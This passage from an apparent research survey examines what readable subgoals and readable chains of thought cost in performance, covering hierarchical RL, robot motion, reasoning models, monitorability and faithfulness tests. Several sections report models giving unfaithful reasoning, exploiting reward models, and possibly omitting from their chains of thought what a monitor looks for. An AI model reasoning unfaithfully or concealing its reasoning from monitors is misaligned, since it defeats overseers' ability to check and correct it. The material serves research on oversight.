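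The task language also worked better between the levels of a hierarchy. On the task with ten conditions, an upper policy that output the task language learned faster than one that chose English instructions, although both controlled the same lower policy. This is weak evidence that legibility slows learning, because the English policy followed Jiang and colleagues' design and chose each instruction by its number in a list, so it could not use the structure of the sentences. Building the instructions from separate choices of ball, direction and destination would have made the comparison fairer, and people could still have read them.

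The task language was only partly readable. One of its unnamed relationships was clearly about the blue ball and another about the purple ball, but the researchers could not easily interpret a third. TALAR's translator turns English into the task language, but an overseer would need the reverse. A person could probably build that reverse translator for this small world, which has only 80 distinct instructions. A larger task language could contain relationships that English has no short phrase for.

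### Subgoals chosen by experts

People can also choose the subgoals directly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to two training exercises from the strategy game. In one, the player has to build a supply depot, then a barracks, and then marines. The researchers made a separate exercise for each step and moved the agent to the next once it scored well enough. They treated the other exercise, collecting minerals and gas, similarly.

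| Method | Training samples (marines; minerals and gas) | Marines score | Minerals and gas score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen subgoals | 3.4 million; 10 million | 6.7 | 478.5 |
| Earlier end-to-end system | 600 million for each | 3 | 3,978 |
| Later end-to-end system | 10 billion for each | 123 | 5,055 |
| Human expert | | 133 | 7,566 |

On the marines exercise, the agent with human-chosen subgoals scored more than twice as high as the earlier system, using less than 1% as much data. The later system scored about 18 times as high as the subgoal agent but used almost 3,000 times as much data. These results fit the pattern in which human-chosen steps help when training data is limited and a less restricted learner does better when there is much more of it. They do not prove it, because the systems also used different networks and nobody trained the subgoal agent on 10 billion samples.

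Human subgoals did not help in the minerals and gas exercise the way they did in the marines exercise. Xu and colleagues suggest that the marines exercise mainly requires doing the right things in order, while the minerals and gas exercise rewards doing each thing efficiently. A list of steps gives the order but not how many workers to send to each mine. The rewards for the separate steps also differed greatly in size, which made training harder.

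The steps did help the researchers find faults. Results varied widely between training runs, and the worst of the five marine-building agents scored only 0.1. Its learning curves showed that it had hardly ever built a barracks, so it had no way to produce marines. The final score alone would not have revealed which step had failed.

### Subgoal discovery since 2025

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, start from items that people have already named and let the agent discover how they depend on each other. In a small crafting game, the agent is given a list that includes wood, stone and pickaxe, but not the rule that a pickaxe requires the other two. It first learns to collect stone and wood. It then deliberately obtains one of them, acts at random, and observes which other items become available. From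 these observations it builds a graph of prerequisites, which it uses to practise the subgoals that matter most for the final one. Khorasani and colleagues report that their method needs less training than existing ones, including in *Minecraft*. People can read the graph because its nodes are ordinary objects, but the method depends on someone having listed the right objects.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) let a model discover subgoals on its own. They trained it to predict the next action of agents that were visiting coloured locations in some order, using data that did not include the agents' goals. Yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, could identify from the model's hidden state which location an agent was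 heading for. The model had learned to represent subgoals because they helped it predict actions.

The researchers then froze this model and trained a second network, a *metacontroller*, to alter the model's hidden state halfway through its layers. The metacontroller learned to keep one alteration in place for many steps before switching to another, and each alteration made the agent head for a particular location. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose among these alterations instead of among individual actions. In the test tasks, the agent had to visit longer sequences of locations in new orders, and it received a reward only for completing a whole sequence. The method learned these tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's actions failed.

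This is strong evidence that subgoals hidden in a network can be effective, and it weakens the case that people need to supply them. It is also mildly encouraging for oversight, since a probe could decode the subgoals. But training the probe required examples labelled with the correct subgoal, which the researchers had because they built the tasks from named locations. Nobody could write those labels for a system whose best subgoals have no human names.

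### Policies written as decision trees

A designer can also make the policy readable without using subgoals. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes a decision tree policy as a series of tests on the state, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the left. Each test leads to another test or to an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so designers usually train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it.

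VIPER, the best-known method of this kind, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). The current tree controls the system, the neural network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the method fits a new tree to all the examples so far. After several rounds it keeps the best tree. VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive:

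weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min over *a* of Q(*s*, *a*).

VIPER weights each state by the difference in value between its best and worst actions. A state whose best action is worth 0.90 and whose worst is worth 0.10 has a weight of 0.80. If the worst action in another state is worth 0.88 and the best is still worth 0.90, that state has a weight of 0.02, so VIPER samples the first state 40 times as often. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, so the weighting favors the decisions that matter most.

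*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER produces much smaller trees than an earlier method that ignored how serious each mistake was, but finds that these trees still do not perform as well as possible for their size. Part of the apparent performance loss from using a readable tree therefore comes from the method used to find the tree.

Making a tree larger lets it copy the network more closely but makes it harder to read. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which rules led VIPER's tree to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The score of such a tree is of little use for measuring how much performance is lost by requiring legibility, unless the tree is small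 enough for a person to follow. Even a small tree explains only the next action, so it may show that a robot turns left when a wall is close, but not that it is heading for the door.

### Robot movements that show their purpose

Robots can also reveal a subgoal through how they move. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups side by side. The shortest path is a straight line, but at first a person nearby can't tell which cup the robot will take. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes *predictable* motion, which is what people expect once they know the goal, from *legible* motion, which lets them infer the goal early. Legible motion is usually exaggerated towards one side.

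The standard definition comes from the roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues. In the form given in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), the legibility of a path *ξ* is

∫ P(*g** | *ξ* up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

This is the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal *g** during the movement, with a weight *f*(*t*) that counts the early part more. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) also gives a formula for the probability. An observer considers a goal likely if the path so far, plus the shortest way to finish it, is not much longer than going straight to that goal.

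Suppose the cups are 50 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. With lengths in centimetres, the formula gives these results for the straight path and for one that first swings to the right:

| Invented example | Observer's probability for the correct cup after about 10 cm | Total path |
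|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 72% | 51.0 cm |
| Early swing to the right | 94% | 52.2 cm |

The legible path is about 2% longer. Training cannot remove the extra length, because any detour is longer than a straight line. A designer can only choose how much length to add, and Dragan and colleagues' method penalizes length so that the robot does not take excessively long detours.

Legibility makes only the robot's own movement less efficient. *Effects of Robot Competency* cites earlier experiments in which legible motion conveyed the robot's intent better and could make people feel safer and more comfortable. If recognising the goal sooner lets a person start their part of the job sooner, the pair may finish earlier even though the robot travels further.

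### When readable subgoals helped and when they hurt

Readable subgoals helped most when rewards were rare and people already had a good description of the task. The ant's coordinates, sentences about coloured balls and the order of buildings in *StarCraft* gave the learner useful feedback long before it could have earned the final reward. Readable subgoals helped less, or did harm, when success depended on fine control that the subgoals did not describe, when people had no convenient way to describe the state, or when a less restricted system had far more data.

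Robot motion is the only one of these cases where legibility unavoidably reduces efficiency, because the same movement is both the action and the message to the observer. When a higher policy passes a subgoal to a lower one, the subgoal can be legible without this loss because the lower policy can still take the most efficient route to it.

None of the learning experiments changed only legibility. Jiang and colleagues' English instructions also had reusable parts, and HIRO's position subgoals also provided an earlier reward. TALAR paired its less readable code with an upper policy that could use the code's structure, but the English version had no such policy. A cleaner experiment would give two systems equally structured subgoals and the same feedback, but express only one set in terms people understand. It would train both systems with several budgets. Until someone runs it, the results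 support giving subgoals a clear structure and an early reward more strongly than they support any particular figure for the performance lost to legibility.

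## What readable reasoning costs in language models

Language models that reason in text already write their steps in words, so researchers can add one requirement at a time and measure how much each one reduces performance. This is harder with subgoals in reinforcement learning, where a readable subgoal usually brings other advantages. The most basic requirement for a language model is that it write down its reasoning at all. A developer might also require it to split a question into parts, get each step right, keep to one language, or stay clear enough for a weaker reader.

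### Splitting a question into parts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave one model the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions, drawn from four test sets, in several formats. One question was whether two rock bands, LostAlone and Guster, had the same number of members. The model shared its base with Anthropic's Claude 1.3, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between formats is unusually well controlled.

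With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely and then chose an answer. In a second format it wrote a sub-question, answered it and wrote the next, all in one continuous text. The third format, *factored decomposition*, used separate contexts:

1. The model listed sub-questions, such as how many members each band had.
2. It answered each sub-question in a fresh context that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions.
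3. It received the answers, revised the list and repeated the process until it had enough information.
4. It answered the original question from the collected sub-questions and answers.

This is a small version of Ought's factored cognition, with a language model in place of the isolated workers.

| Average over four test sets | Free chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
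|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy after a misleading cue | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. For the first, the researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The score is zero if the answer never changes and rises as more of the reasoning affects the answer. For the second, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. For the third, they added a hint at an answer to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion, and measured the fall in accuracy.

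Splitting the question within one context lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five questions in 1,200, which is too few to distinguish from chance. It also tripled the model's sensitivity to inserted mistakes. But it made the model easier to sway with a misleading cue, which stayed in view while the model answered its own sub-questions. Using separate contexts removed most of this effect, since a sub-question about the size of one band need not include the user's suggestion. The cue could still influence the final step, when the model saw the original question again.

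The separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Free reasoning had raised that score by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition raised it by only a third as much. Factored decomposition helped on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, scoring 83.0% against 77.0% without reasoning. On elementary science questions it did worse than answering straight away, scoring 85.7% against 88.0%. One recurring fault was a sub-question that made no sense by itself, a difficulty Stuhlmüller foresaw for tasks that do not split.

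Some of the lost accuracy may be a direct result of the higher faithfulness. If a model relies on its written steps, a mistake in those steps will lead it to a wrong answer, whereas a model that ignores its steps might still recover.

### Grading each step

The main experiments on process feedback also date from before 2025. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school mathematics. Both methods produced about the same number of right answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. But achieving a low rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with correct answers required either process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. In the best results, that rate was 3.4%, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

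Process feedback also improved the answers on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on final answers alone. Each model then chose the solution it scored highest from up to 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

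By that measure the legibility tax was minus 5.8 points, meaning that the reward model trained on step feedback did better. This is probably because step feedback identifies where a solution went wrong, while a wrong final answer shows only that there was a mistake somewhere. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Both models only selected among finished solutions, so the result does not show that rewarding steps is the better way to train the model that writes the solutions.

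DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained the model mainly by rewarding correct outcomes, using programs to check the final answers to mathematics problems and run the model's code. A first version, R1-Zero, began reinforcement learning without any examples of written reasoning, and its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

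DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. People cannot label enough steps, and automatic labels were not good enough. A system in training also learns to exploit the reward model, so the developer must keep retraining the reward model, which takes additional resources. These reasons concern the work of grading steps and the risk that a model learns to exploit the grades. They do not imply that readable steps make a model worse at its task. They are also weaker where no program can check the final answer, as in the literature reviews that Ought hoped to automate.

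Grading steps for correctness does not make them easier to follow, either. Roytburg and colleagues compared a process reward model's scores for reasoning with how much that reasoning helped weaker models. The correlation was close to zero, both across all the reasoning they tested and on problems that every model had solved.

### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek's R1-Zero often switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore added a *language consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people found the result more readable. In a later test on a smaller model, language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left the model's mathematics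 scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages while reasoning but usually gave the final answer in the language of the question. One would expect this because training normally uses an outcome reward, which grades only the answer. The models mixed languages more on harder subjects. This pattern is consistent with mixing being useful on hard problems, but it would also appear if models simply drifted between languages more during long, difficult reasoning.

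A more direct test is to forbid language mixing and measure the effect on accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. When the model was given Chinese prompts and could write only in Chinese, its accuracy on a set of competition problems fell by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop. On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's university entrance examination, however, mixing seemed to lower its accuracy. The researchers then trained a probe to decide when the model should switch languages, and accuracy improved across their test sets, so the model's own switching had been far from optimal.

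The drop of 5.6 points probably overstates how much performance a developer would lose by restricting a model to one language during training. The researchers restricted QwQ only after it had learned to reason with both languages available. DeepSeek applied its reward during training, so R1 could learn to reason well within the restriction. The benefit to oversight may also be modest, because a bilingual reader or an automated monitor can follow reasoning that moves between English and Chinese. Reasoning that used words with private meanings would impair oversight more.

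### Whether rewarding answers makes reasoning harder to follow

If outcome reward gradually erodes legibility, the most accurate reasoning models should be among the hardest to follow. Roytburg and colleagues looked for this pattern in 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school entrance test. Their main measure of legibility is how often a weaker model can finish a problem when given part of the reasoning, averaged over many cut-off points. They used only problems that all the large models had solved, so a model could not score well merely because its problems were easier.

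More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning. The correlation was −0.39, on a scale where −1 means the two rankings were exact opposites, and it barely changed after the researchers controlled for length. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in usefulness.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
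| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 4th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 11th |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th | 2nd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 12th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 1st |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the clearest exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning of the 12 models. The general pattern is also weaker than one would expect from the headline figure. The correlation between the models' rankings by overall accuracy and by usefulness is only about −0.17, and chance often produces a correlation of that size with so few models.

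Length correlated more strongly with usefulness, at 0.68. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens per problem, while Gemma-3-12B averaged 686. The models that helped weaker readers most therefore often used more computing, even where they lost no accuracy.

Reasoning that is useful to a small model matters for oversight only if it also helps someone find errors. Roytburg and colleagues found that it did in mathematics. They had weak monitors judge whether solutions were right, and scored the monitors on a scale where 1 means flagging every wrong solution and no correct ones. On problems that most of the models had got wrong, the monitors scored 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On the logic puzzles, more useful reasoning led to fewer false alarms but did not help monitors catch more errors. In science, more useful reasoning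 made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model cannot check facts it doesn't know, however clearly they are set out.

These comparisons are between finished models that differ in size, data and training method, so they cannot show that outcome reward caused the differences. Following one model through training gives better evidence. In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined in 2025, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied small models trained on problems with checkable answers and found that gains in ability were only loosely connected to gains in monitorability. In one model the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere, while in another they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in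 coding.

Pachocki and colleagues reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Such a model might write clear English but leave out whatever a monitor is looking for, so reading its output would not reveal the change.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they found may exist because developers have never tried to avoid it. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and often brevity, but not usefulness to a weaker reader. Prover-verifier games are one attempt to reward that usefulness directly, by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

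### The dispute over illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) provides the most striking evidence that outcome reward produces unreadable text. It reports that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models were much more legible. Across 14 models, larger ones tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning. When Jose cut off the reasoning where it became hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%. If the paper is right, the models were using text that nobody could follow, and they used it most on harder problems, where oversight matters most.

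The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had often used R1 but had rarely seen anything like this. The samples looked like the output of a badly configured server. R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and setup errors can make it produce almost random words in both its reasoning and its answers. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on R1 and changed only the hosting company. R1 attempted each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read.

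| DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the paper, 29.4% of R1's reasoning scored above 7 for illegibility. With the second host, nothing scored above 5, and the three samples that scored exactly 5 were merely clumsy. Both hosts seem to have rounded the model's weights to the same precision, so rounding probably didn't cause the difference. The second host's version also gave better answers, especially on the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable. It got 48% of those wrong, compared with 78% for the original host's version. If the illegible reasoning were a useful private language, the original version should have done better on those questions.

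Jose replied that the argument about faulty hosting was "pretty convincing" and that the paper did not support some of its claims with good evidence. Jose said the right course would have been to test each host's version for ability before relying on it. Jose also said that other readers had found the grader too harsh on reasoning that was difficult but legible.

Jose gave up some conclusions but still held that a model may get some use out of unreadable text even if readable text would serve it better, which would be a problem for monitoring. Nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run had not tested this, since it shows only that R1 did better with legible reasoning than with the gibberish. The experiment in which Jose cut the reasoning short bears on the question more directly, but the 53% drop is hard to interpret alone because stopping a model halfway through a hard problem would usually reduce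 its accuracy even if the reasoning were legible. Jose had also taken 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although some individual questions showed a positive or negative one.

The correction removes most of the evidence that R1 itself reasons illegibly. It does not affect DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero mixed languages. Jose also thought, without much confidence, that the results for QwQ were probably less sensitive to the choice of host. The remaining evidence gives little support to the idea that unreadable reasoning makes a model more accurate.

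### Reasoning without text

Comparing a model that reasons in text with one that reasons in its hidden states shows how much performance a model loses by writing its steps down. Researchers have built two main kinds of model that reason in hidden states, called latent reasoners.

Coconut replaces the text with continuous thoughts, which are hidden states fed back into the model. Training starts from a model that has learned from written solutions. It then replaces the written steps one at a time, from first to last, with a few continuous thoughts each, until only the question and the answer remain as text. The training signal covers only the remaining text, so nothing specifies what the continuous thoughts should contain.

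In the original 2024 tests, Hao and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On grade-school mathematics it reached 34.1% accuracy, against 42.9% for written reasoning. On ProsQA, where the model must find a route through a network of invented categories, it reached 97.0%, against 77.5%. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains the contrast by how firmly each kind of reasoning settles on one option. Writing a token fixes a single choice, which keeps the intermediate results of a calculation exact, while a continuous thought keeps several paths open, which suits search but makes arithmetic less precise.

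Recurrent-depth or looped models keep the text but repeat some or all of their layers, so that

effective depth = layers used once + loops × repeated layers.

Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes a model from 2025 with 3.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It has two layers at the start, four that repeat and two at the end. With 32 loops its effective depth is

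4 + 32 × 4 = 132 layers.

The developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Its ability to choose sensible endings for everyday passages levelled off after about eight loops, but its mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

The best latent reasoning methods so far roughly match the accuracy of written reasoning, though they should exceed it if the bandwidth argument is right. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier methods equalled written reasoning in models the size of GPT-2 but fell behind above a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. Fan and colleagues blame two features of these methods. Many still produce their latent steps one after another, so they keep much of the delay of writing. Their training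 also gives each latent step no clear target, so the steps can drift away from useful computation.

LOTUS places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer and passes all of them through the model together several times. Training pushes each position to match the corresponding word of a written solution. In a model with 3 billion parameters, LOTUS scored within one point of written reasoning on grade-school mathematics and did better on average on other sets of mathematics problems. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than writing compact equations and 6.9 times faster than writing full sentences. Applying the model's ordinary output layer to these positions also recovered most of the intended steps, so latent reasoning trained in this way is partly readable.

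Other recent comparisons show a similar trade of a little accuracy for a lot of speed. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measured two existing methods, one that kept 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed and one that kept 91% at 3.9 times the speed. The paper's own method kept 97% at 3.9 times the speed, so if written reasoning solved 60% of a set of problems, this method would solve about 58%. In the recommendation system described in *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), replacing the written reasoning with ten latent tokens cut output from 2,840 tokens per case to 122, and the recommendations were about as good.

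On this evidence, writing out the steps takes more time and computing but reduces accuracy little, if at all. But the mathematical tests used small models and mostly easy problems, and LOTUS was trained to imitate human-readable solutions, which makes it a poor test of what a large model might discover if training let it develop its own latent reasoning. Silver and Sutton's prediction that better mechanisms of thought exist remains largely untested.

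A developer can also forgo looping while keeping the text, and this has a price of its own. Raschka reports a September 2026 study called SMELT, which compared looped and ordinary models with nearly the same computing per token, number of parameters and memory use. It estimated that the looped models needed between 6.8% and 18% less training computing to predict text equally well. Seen from the other side, an ordinary model needs

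1/(1 − 0.068) − 1 ≈ 7% to 1/(1 − 0.18) − 1 ≈ 22%

more. In Leike's terms, a ban on looping would be a training tax of roughly that size. Bai (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, reports a gain of 2.1 points over ten tasks from a new looped design with 3 billion parameters.

Looping can complement written reasoning. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), combining the two improved a coding model more than expected from their separate gains. Written steps divide the problem, and the loops improve the computation behind each step. Raschka also describes an experiment from August 2026 in which a model with a billion parameters received its previous hidden state alongside each new token. It wrote shorter reasoning on competition mathematics with no loss of accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

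It is unclear how much a ban on looping would improve legibility. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* that extra loops made a model harder to monitor on some tasks when it was told to conceal its reasons. But they also found that looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

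### Paying in computing

A developer who wants more of the reasoning in the text can also use a smaller model and let it write more. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen internally. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. It gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems, then tested each one at several lengths of reasoning. It could then compare how monitorable large and small models were when they were equally capable.

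These comparisons are the source of the monitorability tax, the price of running a smaller, more monitorable model for longer. Its size depends on how many extra tokens that model needs. The computing for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so suppose a model with 40 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 10 billion needs 8,000 (invented figures). The ratio of their computing is

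(10 × 8,000) / (40 × 1,000) = 2,

which is a tax of 100%. The smaller model also has to produce eight times as many tokens in sequence. Each one takes less time, but the user may still wait longer, and OpenAI's comparison left waiting time out.

OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so some of the differences may be due to chance in a particular training run. The tests of ability also resembled the training problems. The exchange is limited too, because a task that needs the largest model at full effort may be beyond any smaller model, however long its reasoning.

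Questioning a model after it answers can take less computation, because a developer needs to do it only when an answer calls for a closer look. OpenAI kept a model's original reasoning and answer in its context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether it had really used a hint. The chain of thought behind the model's reply gave monitors more information than the original reasoning alone, particularly when the original reasoning was short. The replies alone helped less. OpenAI tried few kinds of question and called the results preliminary.

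Better pretraining is likely to make written reasoning harder to preserve. Pachocki and colleagues linked the growing ability to reason without a chain of thought to lower *perplexity*, meaning more accurate prediction of text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of this relationship and called on all the leading companies to publish it for their own models. If the relationship continues to hold, a developer that wants to keep a model dependent on written steps will have to pay for longer reasoning and also forgo some improvements in pretraining, which raise performance on almost everything else the model does.

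## Whether readable steps show how the work was done

Accepting lower accuracy or using more computing to get readable steps is much less worthwhile if those steps have little to do with how the system reached its answer. An overseer could still check them for mistakes, but could not use them to learn why the system made a choice or to predict what it would do in a different case. Nobody can yet read most of a large network's internal computation, so researchers can't simply compare it with the chain of thought. They test indirectly whether the chain of thought is faithful to that computation, by changing something and seeing how the text and the answer change.

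### Altering the steps and planting hints

One standard test alters the model's reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or added errors to it and found that the models could still reach the correct answer, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). Jia and Mu's test for load-bearing steps is similar.

The results are easy to over-interpret. Suppose a researcher changes "the pharmacy closes at noon" to "the pharmacy closes at two" in a van planner's written reasoning. If the planner still sends the van to the pharmacy first, the sentence may have had no effect, or the planner may have corrected it because it contradicted the original request. If the planner moves the pharmacy to later in the day, the sentence affected the route, but something missing from the written reasoning may have affected it more, so the test can't establish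 that the reasoning is complete.

The other standard test plants a hint:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. The researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. If 40 answers out of 100 switch to C and the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, averaged over several kinds of hint. Another study, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary language models,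 but it used only one kind of hint, in which the user appears to favour an answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a hint test covers one known cue and one expected effect. A model could acknowledge every planted hint and still leave out influences that nobody planted. The paper therefore looks for unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary requests. In one case, a model wrote in its chain of thought that it chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* because the show had been a big hit, and the paper classes this explanation as unfaithful. In other cases the model gave no false reason, but nobody could have predicted its action from what it wrote.

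### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

The most detailed evidence from ordinary questions comes from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions that must have opposite answers. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes.

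Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example the paper prints, it reasoned correctly about the two hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, and there it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, and someone who read only one would not learn that the model changed its standard when the places swapped positions in the question.

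The full test had 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as locations and film release dates, and each of 15 models answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or towards no.
- That lean favoured the wrong answer to the question on which it did worse.

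| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The highest rate corresponds to about 650 pairs and the lowest to two. Models that reason at length before answering did best, but more reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate went up slightly. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit, but at the higher one it kept reasoning and sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no.

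Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and its written steps may then accurately show how it reasoned from those facts. This could explain many of the pairs in which the model gave, say, two release dates for the same film. It can't explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts but argued differently, which made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs in the models that had enough pairs to analyse. Signs of the lean towards yes or no also appeared in the models' internal numbers before any reasoning began.

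The low unfaithfulness rates call for as much caution as the high ones. The test detects only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers, so it misses cases where a model answers both questions correctly by a process that its written steps don't show. Arcuschin and colleagues also estimate that about 2% of their questions remained ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the best models' unfaithfulness rates.

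Their second experiment used problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. The researchers kept only correct answers, and looked for steps that were plainly illogical but that the model presented as sound. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ

has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example with *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, and gave the right answer, *n* = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same company, in all three companies tested.

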